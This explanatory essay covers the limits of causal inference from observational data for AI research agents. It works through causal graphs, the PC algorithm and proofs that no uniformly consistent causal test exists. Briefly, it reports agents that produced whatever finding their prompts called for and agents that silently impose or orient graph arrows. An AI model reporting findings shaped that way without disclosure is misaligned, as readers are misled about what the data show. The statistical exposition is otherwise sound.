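# What AI research agents can and cannot conclude about causes from observational data

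## Causal graphs, observational data and two kinds of statistical guarantee

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that chooses analyses, runs code and writes up findings with little human direction. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) lists data analysis, genetic analysis and the reproduction of published studies among the tasks researchers already give such agents. The data are often observational, meaning somebody recorded them without setting the value of the suspected cause. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proves that, under the usual assumptions of automated causal discovery, no sample size guarantees a low chance of error when inferring causes from such data.

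*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system, CoDaS, that runs into the problem. CoDaS searched about four weeks of wearable and smartphone records from 7,497 adults in the United States for anything that correlated with their scores on a depression questionnaire. Its top candidate was irregular sleep. People whose sleep duration varied more had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.252 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Social app use at night had a similar correlation, 0.246. The system then has to decide whether to write that using social apps at night makes people depressed.

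At least three explanations fit the correlation. Scrolling late may worsen mood, depressed people may lie awake and reach for their phones, or something else, such as chronic pain or a night shift, may cause both. CoDaS's Critic component flags a possible shared cause for candidates like this one, and the system keeps them as hypotheses. CoDaS also checks that each correlation holds after adjusting for demographic variables and biomarkers it has already validated, though Kim and colleagues note that this control cannot rule out an unmeasured common cause.

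More participants would not help much here. With a sample of 7,497, the probability of detecting a correlation of 0.10 is above 99%, so chance is a poor explanation for a correlation of 0.246. Some correlations are less secure. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American survey data on vitamin D and depression but opposite instructions, and each agent produced the finding its prompt called for by making defensible choices of sample and adjustment. Even when a correlation is secure and exact, there is still the question of what it can establish about causes, and stating that question properly requires some definitions.

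### Seeing and setting

*Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts predicting a person's health given that they take vitamin C with predicting their health if somebody gives them vitamin C. Observing that a variable X has the value x changes nothing, whereas an intervention sets X to x from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes.

The notes give an example with eight people. Four take vitamins and are healthy; four take none and are unhealthy. Suppose that the healthy four would be healthy without vitamins and that the other four would be unhealthy with them. Write X = 1 for taking vitamins, Y = 1 for being healthy and E for the average. Then:

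- Difference on seeing: E(Y | X = 1) − E(Y | X = 0) = 1
- Difference on setting: E(Y | set X = 1) − E(Y | set X = 0) = 0

The difference when X is set is the causal effect, which statisticians write as θ. The gap between the two lines would be explained by a confounder, a common cause of two variables that can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. Wealth, for instance, might make people both more likely to take vitamins and healthier. In a randomised experiment, a coin toss decides who takes the vitamins, so nothing about the people can influence X, and the two differences are equal.

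### What a causal graph implies

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. It has no loops, so nobody can follow the arrows from a variable back to itself, and statisticians call it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Intervening on X amounts to erasing every arrow that points into X and leaving the rest alone. If Z is a confounder of X and Y, with arrows into both, the two predictions come out as:

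- On seeing: p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x), summing over z
- On setting: p(y | set x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z), summing over z

Only the last factor differs. Among people who choose to take vitamins, the distribution of incomes is p(z | x). If everybody had to take them, it would be the distribution in the whole population, p(z). An analyst can therefore use the formula to compute the effect from observational data, provided the data include Z.

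The formula also assumes that the graph is known. Learning the graph from data requires assumptions that connect its arrows with patterns of dependence. The basic one is the Markov assumption, which is that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. Its consequences are easiest to see with three variables, A, B and C, with B in the middle. In the invented examples below, "given B" means among people who share the same value of B.

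| Pattern | Example | A and C overall | A and C given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | Street noise breaks sleep; broken sleep lowers mood | Dependent | Independent |
| Fork: A ← B → C | Night shifts cause both late app use and low mood | Dependent | Independent |
| Collider: A → B ← C | Street noise and evening coffee both break sleep | Independent | Dependent |

In the collider example, noise and coffee are unrelated in the population. But among people who slept badly, learning that the street was quiet makes coffee a more likely cause. Selection into a study can mislead in the same way. If two unrelated traits both make people more likely to join, the traits will correlate among the participants.

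The same logic applies to larger graphs through a rule called d-separation. A path between two variables is blocked, meaning it carries no dependence, if it passes through a chain or fork variable that the analyst has held fixed, or through a collider when the analyst has held fixed neither the collider nor anything downstream of it. Two variables are independent, given the variables held fixed, when every path between them is blocked.

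Under the Markov assumption, missing arrows in a causal graph imply independences in the data. Causal discovery infers missing arrows from independences, so it also needs faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from missing arrows and none from effects that cancel exactly. Suppose late app use raised mood by 0.3 units through contact with friends, but also reduced sleep by 0.6 units, and each unit of sleep raised mood by 0.5 units. The path through sleep would contribute (−0.6) × 0.5 = −0.3, so the total effect would be zero and app use would be uncorrelated with mood despite affecting it along two paths. Faithfulness rules this out. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would require the effects along different paths to balance exactly, which there is no reason to expect.

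Even with both assumptions, independences alone cannot distinguish some causal graphs. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply the same single independence. They form a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same independences. The collider, A → B ← C, is the only graph in its class. Equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among triples whose outer two variables have no arrow between them (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012, *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*).

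The situation is worse with only two variables. The graphs "rain → wet lawn" and "wet lawn → rain" fit any joint record of rain and wet lawns equally well. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, people prefer the first because they already know that watering a lawn does not bring rain.

### From independence tests to arrows

Four variables can be enough to do better. The standard procedure is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, one of a family of methods that use tests of independence. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found methods from this family in 38 of the 72 medical studies they reviewed in *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*. Some agents now choose the PC algorithm unprompted, as *CausalAgent* (2026) shows with a biology dataset.

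The algorithm assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, and also that no two measured variables share an unmeasured common cause. In *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) work through an example that is also standard in the theoretical literature. Let X1 be street noise, X2 evening coffee, X3 broken sleep and X4 low mood. Suppose the tests find that X1 and X2 are independent, that both are independent of X4 given X3, and that the only other independences are those implied by these.

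1. Draw a plain line between every pair of variables, six lines in all.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent outright. This removes X1–X2. Note that nothing had to be held fixed to separate them.
3. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent given one neighbour. This removes X1–X4 and X2–X4. Note that X3 separated them. Holding two neighbours fixed at once removes nothing further, so X1–X3, X2–X3 and X3–X4 remain.
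4. Look for triples whose outer variables have no line between them. The middle variable is a collider exactly when it was not needed to separate the outer two. X1 and X2 came apart without X3, so the arrows are X1 → X3 ← X2.
5. Orient what is left without creating new colliders. If X4 pointed at X3, then X3 would be a collider between X1 and X4, yet it was X3 that separated them. So the last arrow is X3 → X4.

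The output is a single graph, the only member of its equivalence class. The procedure infers from observational records alone, with no information about which variable came earlier, that broken sleep lowers mood and not the reverse. The size of the effect can also be calculated. For variables with two values, it is the rate of low mood among people with broken sleep minus the rate among everyone else. For many datasets, the algorithm leaves some lines without arrowheads. FCI, an algorithm related to PC, allows for unmeasured common causes but determines the direction of fewer arrows.

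All of this assumes the independences are known. With a real sample, the algorithm has to test for each one at a chosen error level. Wrongly removing a line early on changes which tests come later, which can greatly change the resulting graph. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on yeast data covering 5,361 genes in only 63 organisms, shuffling the order of the variables 25 times. Each run drew roughly 5,000 lines, about 2,000 of which appeared in at most half of the orderings. Their modified versions of the algorithm remove the dependence on order, but individual tests on a finite sample can still be wrong.

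### A test that may decline to answer

For causal questions, Robins and colleagues use a statistical test with three outcomes instead of the usual two. Given n observations, it returns 0 for "no effect" (θ = 0), 1 for "effect" (θ ≠ 0) or 2 for "no conclusion". Returning 1 when there is no effect or 0 when there is one is an error, but returning 2 never is. A test that always returned 2 would therefore never make an error. To exclude it, they require a test to be non-trivial: under at least one possible truth, the probability that it returns 0 or 1 must tend to one as the sample grows.

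They construct such a test for an exposure X that precedes an outcome Y, where unmeasured confounders may exist. The test measures the difference in the rate of Y between exposed and unexposed people. It returns "no effect" if the difference is smaller than √(log n / n), and "no conclusion" otherwise. For a sample the size of CoDaS's, the threshold is about 0.035. If app use and depression scores were split at their medians, a correlation of 0.25 would give a difference of roughly 0.16, so the test would return "no conclusion". It can never return "effect" in this setting, because a confounder could always account for a dependence between X and Y. A lack of dependence is informative only because faithfulness rules out a causal effect that confounding cancels exactly.

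### Pointwise and uniform consistency

A test is consistent if its chance of error approaches zero as the sample grows. This definition has a weaker and a stronger form, and the dispute over causal discovery is about the difference between them. Let P be a possible truth, meaning a causal graph with a probability distribution that the assumptions allow, and let φₙ be the test's output on n observations.

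A test φₙ is pointwise consistent if, for every P with θ = 0, the probability under P that φₙ = 1 tends to 0, and, for every P with θ ≠ 0, the probability under P that φₙ = 0 tends to 0.

Uniform consistency requires that the supremum, over all P with θ = 0, of the probability that φₙ = 1 tends to 0 as n grows. It also requires that, for every δ > 0, the supremum, over all P with |θ| ≥ δ, of the probability that φₙ = 0 tends to 0.

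The supremum is the worst-case error probability at that sample size, meaning the highest that any allowed truth produces or, if there is no highest, the ceiling that these probabilities approach. The two definitions differ in whether the sample size needed can depend on the truth. Under pointwise consistency, some sample size is large enough for each truth, but the analyst does not know which. Under uniform consistency, the analyst can choose a sample size in advance that keeps the chance of error small for every allowed truth. Zhang and Spirtes (2003) observe in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* that the error bounds of a method that is only pointwise consistent depend on the size of the effect, which is what the analyst wanted to learn.

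Many everyday statistical methods have the stronger guarantee. One example is testing whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has a mean of zero. With 1,050 observations, a researcher can conclude that the mean is not zero whenever the sample average is more than 0.0605 from zero. If the true mean is zero, this rule gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the true mean is 0.1, the rule misses the difference about 10% of the time, which is the highest miss rate for any mean at least 0.1 from zero. At 0.2, it misses about three times in a million. The researcher can choose the sample size in advance without knowing anything about the mean. With 4,000 observations and a cut-off of 0.05, the two error rates fall to about 0.16% and 0.08%, and more observations can make them as low as anyone likes.

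The guarantee depends on the margin δ. A mean of 0.01 would need about 105,000 observations for the same 10%, and no sample size suffices for means arbitrarily close to zero. This is rarely a problem, since effects that small seldom matter. Correlations, differences in rates and causal effects in randomised experiments behave like the normal mean. But Robins and colleagues found that when observational data may have unmeasured confounders, the worst case stays bad even for effects well away from zero.

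### Too little data, no identification, no uniform guarantee

An agent that cannot answer a causal question may simply have too few observations. CoDaS also searched a cohort of 497 students, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting correlations of 0.13 or more. It would usually have missed a correlation of 0.05. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation would have required about 3,100 students.

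Recruiting more participants does not help when a causal quantity is not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if the assumptions and the full distribution of the observed variables, which an infinite sample would reveal, are enough to determine it. The effect of app use on depression is not identifiable from those two variables alone. Their joint distribution is compatible with an effect in either direction, or with a confounder and no effect, and assuming faithfulness does not rule out any of these explanations. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise. The agent needs another kind of information, such as a measured confounder, another variable that distinguishes the explanations, or an intervention.

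In the four-variable case, the effect of broken sleep on mood is identifiable, but estimates of it carry no uniform guarantee. If the agent knew the full distribution, it could see that the independences hold exactly and infer the arrows from them. From a sample, it can conclude only that a correlation is close to zero. In a rival graph, low mood breaks sleep, and noise and coffee act on both. Sleep has no effect on mood in that graph, yet with suitable arrow strengths the graph produces data arbitrarily close to the original pattern without violating faithfulness. Robins and colleagues proved that no uniformly consistent estimator of the effect exists in this case, even when every common cause has been measured. More data can rule out any particular rival, but a closer one always remains, so the agent cannot guarantee a small worst-case chance of error at any sample size.

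## The proof that no sample size is large enough

In the 1990s, two accounts of what observational data can establish seemed to contradict each other. Statisticians generally held that a study without randomisation cannot estimate a causal effect consistently unless the researchers adjust for every confounder and know the order in which events occurred. But in 1993 Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published algorithms that infer some causes without requiring either condition. They proved that the algorithms are correct when given the full distribution of the measured variables, and pointwise consistency follows if the tests of independence are good enough. *The Grand Leap* (2012), a sceptical essay that Paul Humphreys and David Freedman first published in 1996, describes algorithms that "purport to discover causal structure from empirical data" without specific knowledge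 of the subject.

Scheines and Spirtes then worked on the contradiction with James Robins and Larry Wasserman. They concluded that both accounts could be right. Under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, the algorithms are pointwise consistent, but no algorithm is uniformly consistent, so nobody can choose a large enough sample without already knowing the truth.

### A large effect with almost no correlation

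Their simplest example is about smoking. X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all the common causes of X and Y. Each variable is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data do not include Z.

- X = 0.9 Z + noise
- Y = 0.72 X + c Z + noise

An intervention that raises X by one unit raises Y by 0.72 units on average, whatever the value of c. But the correlation between X and Y is 0.72 + 0.9c, because the path through Z contributes 0.9c.

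When c is −0.8, the correlation is exactly zero. Whatever makes people smoke more also protects them from disease, by just enough to offset the harm. Faithfulness excludes this case, but it allows every other value of c, however close to −0.8. At c = −0.79 the correlation is 0.009, and an analyst would need roughly 97,000 observations for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At c = −0.799 the correlation is 0.0009, and the required sample rises to roughly 9.7 million. If the data included Z, the analyst could hold it fixed and would need fewer than 80 observations to detect the effect.

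The pointwise consistent test from the previous section returns "no effect" when the measured association is below √(log n / n), and "no conclusion" otherwise. With the same cut-off for the correlation, its chances of wrongly returning "no effect" are:

| c | Correlation of X and Y | 10,000 observations | 1 million observations | 100 million observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.79 | 0.009 | 98% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
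| −0.799 | 0.0009 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Under 0.01% |
| −0.7999 | 0.00009 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Each row illustrates pointwise consistency. For any fixed c other than −0.8, the chance of error eventually falls to almost nothing, though the last row would need a still larger sample to show this. The test is not uniformly consistent because, as the columns show, at every sample size some value of c makes an error almost certain, even though the effect of smoking is 0.72 throughout.

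### The proof for variables with two values

The table describes one test, and Theorem 1 of the 2003 paper rules out a better one. The theorem concerns an exposure X and a later outcome Y, each with two values, and an earlier variable Z that has finitely many values and may affect both. If the data include Z, uniformly consistent tests of whether X affects Y exist. If the data omit Z, pointwise consistent tests exist, but no non-trivial test is uniformly consistent.

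The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a non-trivial, uniformly consistent test exists. Because the test is non-trivial, it must settle on "effect" or "no effect" under at least one possible truth P, with probability tending to one as the sample grows. If that answer is wrong under P, the test is not uniformly consistent, which contradicts the assumption. The rest of the proof therefore assumes that the answer is right.

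Take a test that settles on "effect". Let X be late app use and Y low mood, and suppose that under P low mood affects 40% of late users and 20% of other people, with equal numbers in the two groups. Now consider a rival truth in which a hidden variable divides people into four types and fixes both their app use and their mood:

| Hidden type | Share of people | Late app use | Low mood |
|---|---|---|---|
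| 0 | 40% | No | No |
| 1 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | Yes |

The rival gives the same distribution of app use and mood as P. But under the rival, mood depends only on a person's type, so 30% of people would have low mood whether everybody used apps at night or nobody did, and the effect is zero. The rival also satisfies faithfulness, because its only independence is between app use and mood given the type, which the missing arrow implies. Since the test receives only X and Y, it returns "effect" with the same probability as under P, and under the rival that answer is wrong. This contradicts both uniform consistency and the weaker pointwise consistency.

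Now take a test that settles on "no effect". If X and Y are dependent under P, a confounder must explain the dependence, and the rival is easy to build: let X cause Y directly and make the confounder irrelevant. The harder case is when X and Y are independent. Robins and colleagues give a general construction for it, which with convenient numbers produces the following 1,000 people:

| Group | People | Late app users | Low mood among users | Low mood among others |
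|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient | 250 | 225 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 25 |
| Vulnerable | 750 | 275 | 250 of 275 (91%) | 250 of 475 (53%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

Someone who did not know which group each person was in would see no association between late app use and low mood. Yet for vulnerable people, late app use raises the rate of low mood from 53% to 91%. Vulnerable people make up three-quarters of the population, so the effect of making everybody use apps at night, compared with nobody, is 0.75 × (0.909 − 0.526), or about 29 percentage points. This effect does not show up as an association because most resilient people use apps at night and most vulnerable people do not.

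This rival violates faithfulness, but a small change fixes that. If the rate of low mood among vulnerable users is 91% instead of 90.9%, low mood becomes slightly more common among users overall (50.05%) than among non-users (50%). Use and low mood are then no longer independent, so the rival is faithful, and the effect is still about 29 points. Detecting the 0.05-point difference with 80% power would take about 31 million people. For a larger sample, the proof uses a smaller change.

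The argument is general because it uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any sample size n and any margin ε, a small enough change to P produces a rival for which the distance between the two distributions of the whole sample is below ε. Returning "no effect" is one such event, so the test does this almost as often under the rival as under P, even though the effect in the rival is large. As n grows, the worst-case chance of this error tends to one. The only uniformly consistent tests are therefore those that never give a definite answer.

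### When an algorithm concludes that one thing causes another

A third variable lets the algorithms conclude that an effect is present, which they can never do from X and Y alone. Suppose an agent has records of street noise, then broken sleep, then low mood, and all three correlate. Suppose also that noise and mood are independent among people who sleep equally badly, and that this is the only independence in the data.

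Under faithfulness, the agent can conclude that broken sleep lowers mood, even if hidden confounders may exist. If something unmeasured, such as chronic pain, affected both sleep and mood, sleep would be a collider, because both noise and pain would affect it. Among people who slept equally badly, noise would then be associated with pain, and so with mood. But noise and mood are independent given sleep, which rules out such a confounder, so only an effect of sleep on mood can explain their correlation.

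Robins and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that this inference, too, has pointwise consistent tests but no uniformly consistent one. Even when there are hidden confounders and the true effect of sleep on mood is quite different from the inferred one, the variables can be arbitrarily close to the required independence.

### Intervals, time order and additional variables

Reporting a range of possible effects does not avoid the problem. A valid 95% confidence interval must contain the true effect at least 95% of the time in large samples, whatever the truth is. To be informative, it must also shrink, meaning that under at least one truth it eventually leaves out every value more than a given distance from the true effect. Theorem 4 shows that no interval does both when confounders may be missing. If one did, an analyst could obtain a uniformly consistent test by checking whether the interval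 contains zero.

Software will still print a narrow interval. In the smoking example with c = −0.79, regressing disease on cigarettes with a million observations would give a 95% interval of about 0.007 to 0.011. That interval is valid for the correlation, but it does not contain the causal effect, which is 0.72.

Theorem 5 deals with data that include every common cause but not the time order. The example is the four-variable graph from the previous section, in which street noise and evening coffee both break sleep, and broken sleep lowers mood. In the linear version used by Zhang and Spirtes, each of the three arrows can be given a strength of 0.5 (in absolute value, with signs chosen so that all correlations are positive). In a rival graph, low mood breaks sleep with strength 2/7, and noise and coffee each affect mood with strength 1/4 and sleep with strength 3/7. All the correlations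 are the same as in the original, but the effect of sleep on mood is zero instead of 0.5.

The exact match again violates faithfulness, but increasing the strength of the noise-to-sleep arrow from 3/7 (about 0.4286) to 0.43 is enough to satisfy it. Noise and mood are then slightly correlated after adjusting for sleep, with a partial correlation of about 0.0012. Detecting that would take roughly 5.5 million observations, and a strength closer to 3/7 would take more. Theorem 5 therefore rules out uniformly consistent tests of any particular non-zero effect size, as well as uniformly consistent estimates and shrinking confidence intervals.

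A hypothesis of zero effect is an exception when only two variables are involved and nothing confounds them. A lack of association then means that neither variable affects the other, because no other path could cancel the effect. An analyst can therefore test for zero effect with a uniform guarantee.

Measuring more variables does not help either. Theorem 6 covers linear models with normal variables, for any set of measured variables that includes the suspected cause B and the outcome C. Robins and colleagues start with a graph that has an arrow between every pair of measured variables, with B and C first in the ordering. Such a graph can reproduce any set of correlations among those variables. They then add an unmeasured variable that affects B with strength x and C with strength y. The direct effect z of B on C now appears in the correlations among the measured variables only as part of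 the sum z + xy.

The data can therefore determine the sum but not z. A sum of 0.25 could come from no effect and a confounder with x = y = 0.5, or from an effect of 0.72 and a confounder that contributes −0.47. If one of these combinations violates faithfulness, another with the same z and almost the same correlations does not. The construction works for two or more measured variables.

### Confounders with many values

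By Theorem 1, measuring the confounder restores the guarantee if the confounder has a fixed, finite number of values. With enough data, an analyst can then compare exposed and unexposed people at each value. Robins and Ritov (1997) had already shown, in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, that the guarantee fails when the confounder is continuous or when the number of values grows with the sample.

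*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) simulates a case based on that proof. The data include the only confounder, W, which is a number between 0 and 1. The simulation divides W's range into 100 times as many bins as there are people. The probability of treatment alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 from one bin to the next. In each bin, the outcome has the same probability as treatment, but treatment has no effect on the outcome.

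Most treated people come from the bins with high probabilities, so 82% of them have the outcome, compared with 18% of untreated people. Comparing people within bins would remove this 64-point gap, but only about one person in a hundred shares a bin with anyone else. Matching each treated person to the untreated person with the most similar W does not help, because the two nearly always come from different bins. The worst case for a larger sample has more bins. Robins and Ritov proved that every uniformly consistent estimator in their setting must use the treatment probabilities, which an experimenter knows from having assigned the treatment.

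A real confounder such as age is unlikely to behave like this. If the risks change gradually with age, people of similar ages are comparable, and suitable assumptions about smoothness restore the guarantee. But the data cannot verify these additional assumptions. Aronow and colleagues also point to cases where smoothness is doubtful, such as recommender systems, which can treat users with almost identical records very differently. Analysts often don't have the probabilities the system used.

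The independence tests inside discovery algorithms have a similar weakness. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) considers tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. It proves that if a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. This is because the later decimal places of Z could encode X. Anyone who knew Z exactly would then know X, and Y would add no information, so X and Y would be independent given Z. If Z were known to only a few decimal places, the same data would look dependent.

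*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) extends the problem to the weaker standard. Without some assumption about smoothness or the form of the distribution, no test of independence given a continuous variable Z can be pointwise consistent and also keep its false alarm rate below a chosen level for each distribution. Some tests can reliably detect dependence above a chosen threshold, and the problem disappears when Z is discrete. The discovery algorithms are therefore pointwise consistent for discrete variables, or for continuous ones under added assumptions such as normality.

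### What the theorem leaves open

These results all concern the worst case. They show that for every sample size there is some possible truth under which a method is likely to be wrong, but they do not establish how often researchers face such cases. In the smoking example, a sample of 100,000 will regularly miss the correlation only if c is within about 0.01 of −0.8. This range narrows as the sample grows, which is why a Bayesian with a fixed, smooth prior can still converge on the right answer.

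The theorem also does not affect claims about association, since tests of correlations and differences in rates keep their uniform guarantee. The problem arises when an agent interprets those associations as causal. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) points out that the usual statistics still work when a confounder is unmeasured, so a larger sample can give a false causal interpretation stronger statistical support.

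Robins and colleagues say researchers could respond by continuing to use pointwise consistent methods, measuring as many confounders as possible, or calculating how much the conclusion would change with different amounts of unmeasured confounding. They describe all of these strategies as controversial.

However, pointwise consistency alone is a weak recommendation. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) shows how easily a method can acquire it. A method can run any procedure that proposes a causal graph alongside a pointwise consistent algorithm, then keep whichever graph scores better on a suitable measure of fit. The combination is pointwise consistent even if the original procedure guesses at random. An agent that asked a language model for a graph could gain pointwise consistency this way without its answers on a realistic sample becoming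 more reliable.

### Why a more capable agent is still bound by it

The theorem also applies to methods developed since 2003, because the proof makes no assumptions about how a test works. A test is any function from the n observations to one of the three answers. This includes classical tests, Bayesian methods and algorithms that search for the graph with the best score. It also includes an agent that cleans the data, fits hundreds of models, has a second agent criticise them and then writes a conclusion. If two causal explanations produce the same data, the agent cannot tell them apart from that data, regardless of its intelligence or computing power.

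Robins and colleagues leave out randomised tests, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. The argument still applies to randomised tests, because if two possible truths give almost the same distribution of data, an agent that adds its own random numbers will give almost the same distribution of answers under both. Shah and Peters include such a random number in their definition of a test, and Sutherland's result also allows for one.

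An agent can also use what it learned in training, which a bare independence test cannot do, and this could make its answers better in practice. It might know, for instance, that nothing that strongly encourages smoking also strongly protects against disease. That would exclude values of c near −0.8, which give the worst cases in the smoking example. But the agent would be relying on a fact from outside the dataset, and its conclusion would be only as secure as that fact. If the knowledge makes some possibilities seem unlikely without excluding them, the worst case does not change.

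*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accordingly predicts that better models will speed up causal discovery, but that identification will still depend on assumptions, prior knowledge and interventions. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) adds that, in practice, an agent may silently forbid an arrow because of something in the literature, or choose a direction for an ambiguous one to make the graph easier to read. A reader who sees only the finished graph cannot then tell which arrows came from the data and which from the agent.

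## The view that causal claims need outside knowledge, and whether a language model can supply it

An agent may have to add facts from its training to a causal graph to draw conclusions about causes. In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge* (1999), Robins and Wasserman concluded that observational studies can never reliably establish or exclude a small causal effect. They added that even a fairly large association does not justify a causal claim unless researchers also know something specific about the subject.

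### The case against automated discovery

Wasserman goes further in his lecture notes at Carnegie Mellon University, in a section headed "Causal Discovery Is Impossible". He argues that any real observational study may have unmeasured confounders, and that the causal effect depends on them because its formula averages over their values. He concludes that nobody can discover causes from observational data, because nobody can estimate a quantity that depends on unmeasured variables.

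The third step is too strong. In a randomised experiment, the effect also depends on traits that nobody measured, yet the notes prove that the simple difference between the two groups estimates it. Assuming faithfulness also makes some effects computable, even when the data omit confounders. Without randomisation, the real obstacle is that very different effects fit almost the same data, as the 2003 theorem shows.

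The notes also raise a more intuitive objection, that the algorithms conclude too much from too little. Take the earlier inference, from records of street noise, sleep and mood, that sleep affects mood and nothing confounds the two. If it were sound, three columns of data would be enough to establish that no illness, job or gene affects both sleep and mood. The notes call this conclusion "astounding" and treat it as a sign that something has gone wrong. They advise researchers to run a randomised study or measure the confounders, and researchers need knowledge of the subject to decide which confounders to measure.

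In *The Grand Leap*, Freedman and Humphreys make the more practical complaint that the algorithms "have no real success stories to report" and solve a problem far removed from drawing causal conclusions from imperfect data.

Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues describe a partial success in *Automated Search for Causal Relations*. A biologist had collected 45 samples of Spartina, a marsh grass, and measured 14 soil properties to find out which affected its growth. One version of regression picked out potassium and copper, while another picked out acidity, magnesium, calcium and copper. The PC algorithm linked only acidity to growth, at each of three significance levels. In a greenhouse experiment, growth varied with acidity at every level of salt, but salt mattered only at pH 6. Almost all the field samples had a pH below 5 or above 7, so the experiment was also consistent with the algorithm finding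 no link between salt and growth.

This is evidence for the algorithm, but from only one case. The experiment varied acidity, salt and aeration, so it could not test what the algorithm implied about the other 12 soil properties. The experiment's results also appeared in a 1979 dissertation, before the algorithm existed, so nobody could have used the algorithm to predict them.

### Why more data may not settle the odds

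Robins and Wasserman's own argument is Bayesian. A Bayesian analyst gives each possible causal graph a prior probability, chooses a distribution for the strengths of its arrows, and updates both on the data. The analyst then computes the posterior odds, which are the probability, given the data, that X affects Y divided by the probability that it does not. For a question about correlation, these odds typically tend to zero or infinity as the sample grows. For a causal question they may do neither, for reasons that Robins and colleagues summarise.

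Suppose X comes before Y and the data show no correlation between them. An effect without confounding would have produced a correlation, which leaves three explanations:

- Nothing confounds X and Y, and X has no effect. The correlation has to be zero.
- Something confounds them, and X has no effect. The correlation could be anything, but happens to be very small.
- Something confounds them, and X has an effect. The two influences nearly cancel.

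As the sample grows, the data count more heavily against both explanations that involve confounding, because fewer of the arrow strengths they allow would give a correlation so close to zero. But the data count against both about equally, so they can make an effect improbable only by making it probable that nothing confounds X and Y. If the absence of confounding was very improbable to begin with, the two confounded explanations keep most of the probability, and the odds between them stay close to the analyst's initial odds.

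A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the prior. Give the two confounded explanations equal prior probability, and let each treat every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely. If the sample correlation is exactly zero, the data favour the unconfounded explanation over either of the others by a factor of about 0.8√n. The probability that X affects Y is then:

| Prior probability of no confounding | 10,000 observations | 1 million observations | 100 million observations |
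|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 28% | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% |

In every row the probability eventually falls towards zero, so enough data outweighs any fixed prior, however small. This is the Bayesian counterpart of pointwise consistency. To get a result about realistic samples, Robins and Wasserman let the prior probability of no confounding shrink as the sample size n grows. If it shrinks faster than a certain power of n (1/√n in this calculation), the posterior odds stay bounded away from zero and infinity. The shrinking prior represents an analyst who finds the absence of confounding very improbable relative to the amount of data available, not one whose beliefs literally change with the sample size.

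A fixed prior is decisive here only because X and Y are uncorrelated. A correlation would leave the question open however large the sample.

Robins and Wasserman argue that the small prior is realistic in epidemiology, econometrics and the social sciences. The world contains so many possible common causes that it would be surprising if none affected both variables. If there were 1,000 candidates, each with an independent 1% chance of affecting both, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. They say practising researchers already think this way, partly from experience.

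### Which prior is reasonable

Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson replied to Robins and Wasserman. In a separate dispute that year, with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, Glymour defended the priors behind the algorithms. *Rabbit Hunting* (Glymour, 1999) discusses an experiment in Texas and Georgia that gave randomly chosen people monthly payments after their release from prison. They were rearrested at rates no different from those of other released prisoners. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments reduced crime. They reasoned that the payments had also discouraged people from working, that unemployment leads to crime, and that the two effects must have cancelled out.

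Glymour's methods rule out this conclusion because they give zero prior probability to effects that cancel exactly. Cartwright objected that whether unemployment causes crime is a factual question, which researchers should test rather than settle by preferring simple explanations. Glymour answered that it is hard to see how anyone could do research with her priors. Under those priors, observational studies would be hopeless, because an analyst can always imagine an unobserved cause that cancels an observed association. Experiments would suffer too, because the treated group nearly always differs from the control group in some way besides the intended treatment.

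The comparison with experiments is only partly fair. Random assignment in Texas and Georgia showed that the programme as a whole made little difference to rearrests, whatever the mechanisms. Cancellation between those mechanisms would only make it unclear why. In an observational study, cancellation can hide the overall effect itself. Assuming that exact cancellation has zero probability also does not answer Robins and Wasserman, whose argument requires only near-cancellation.

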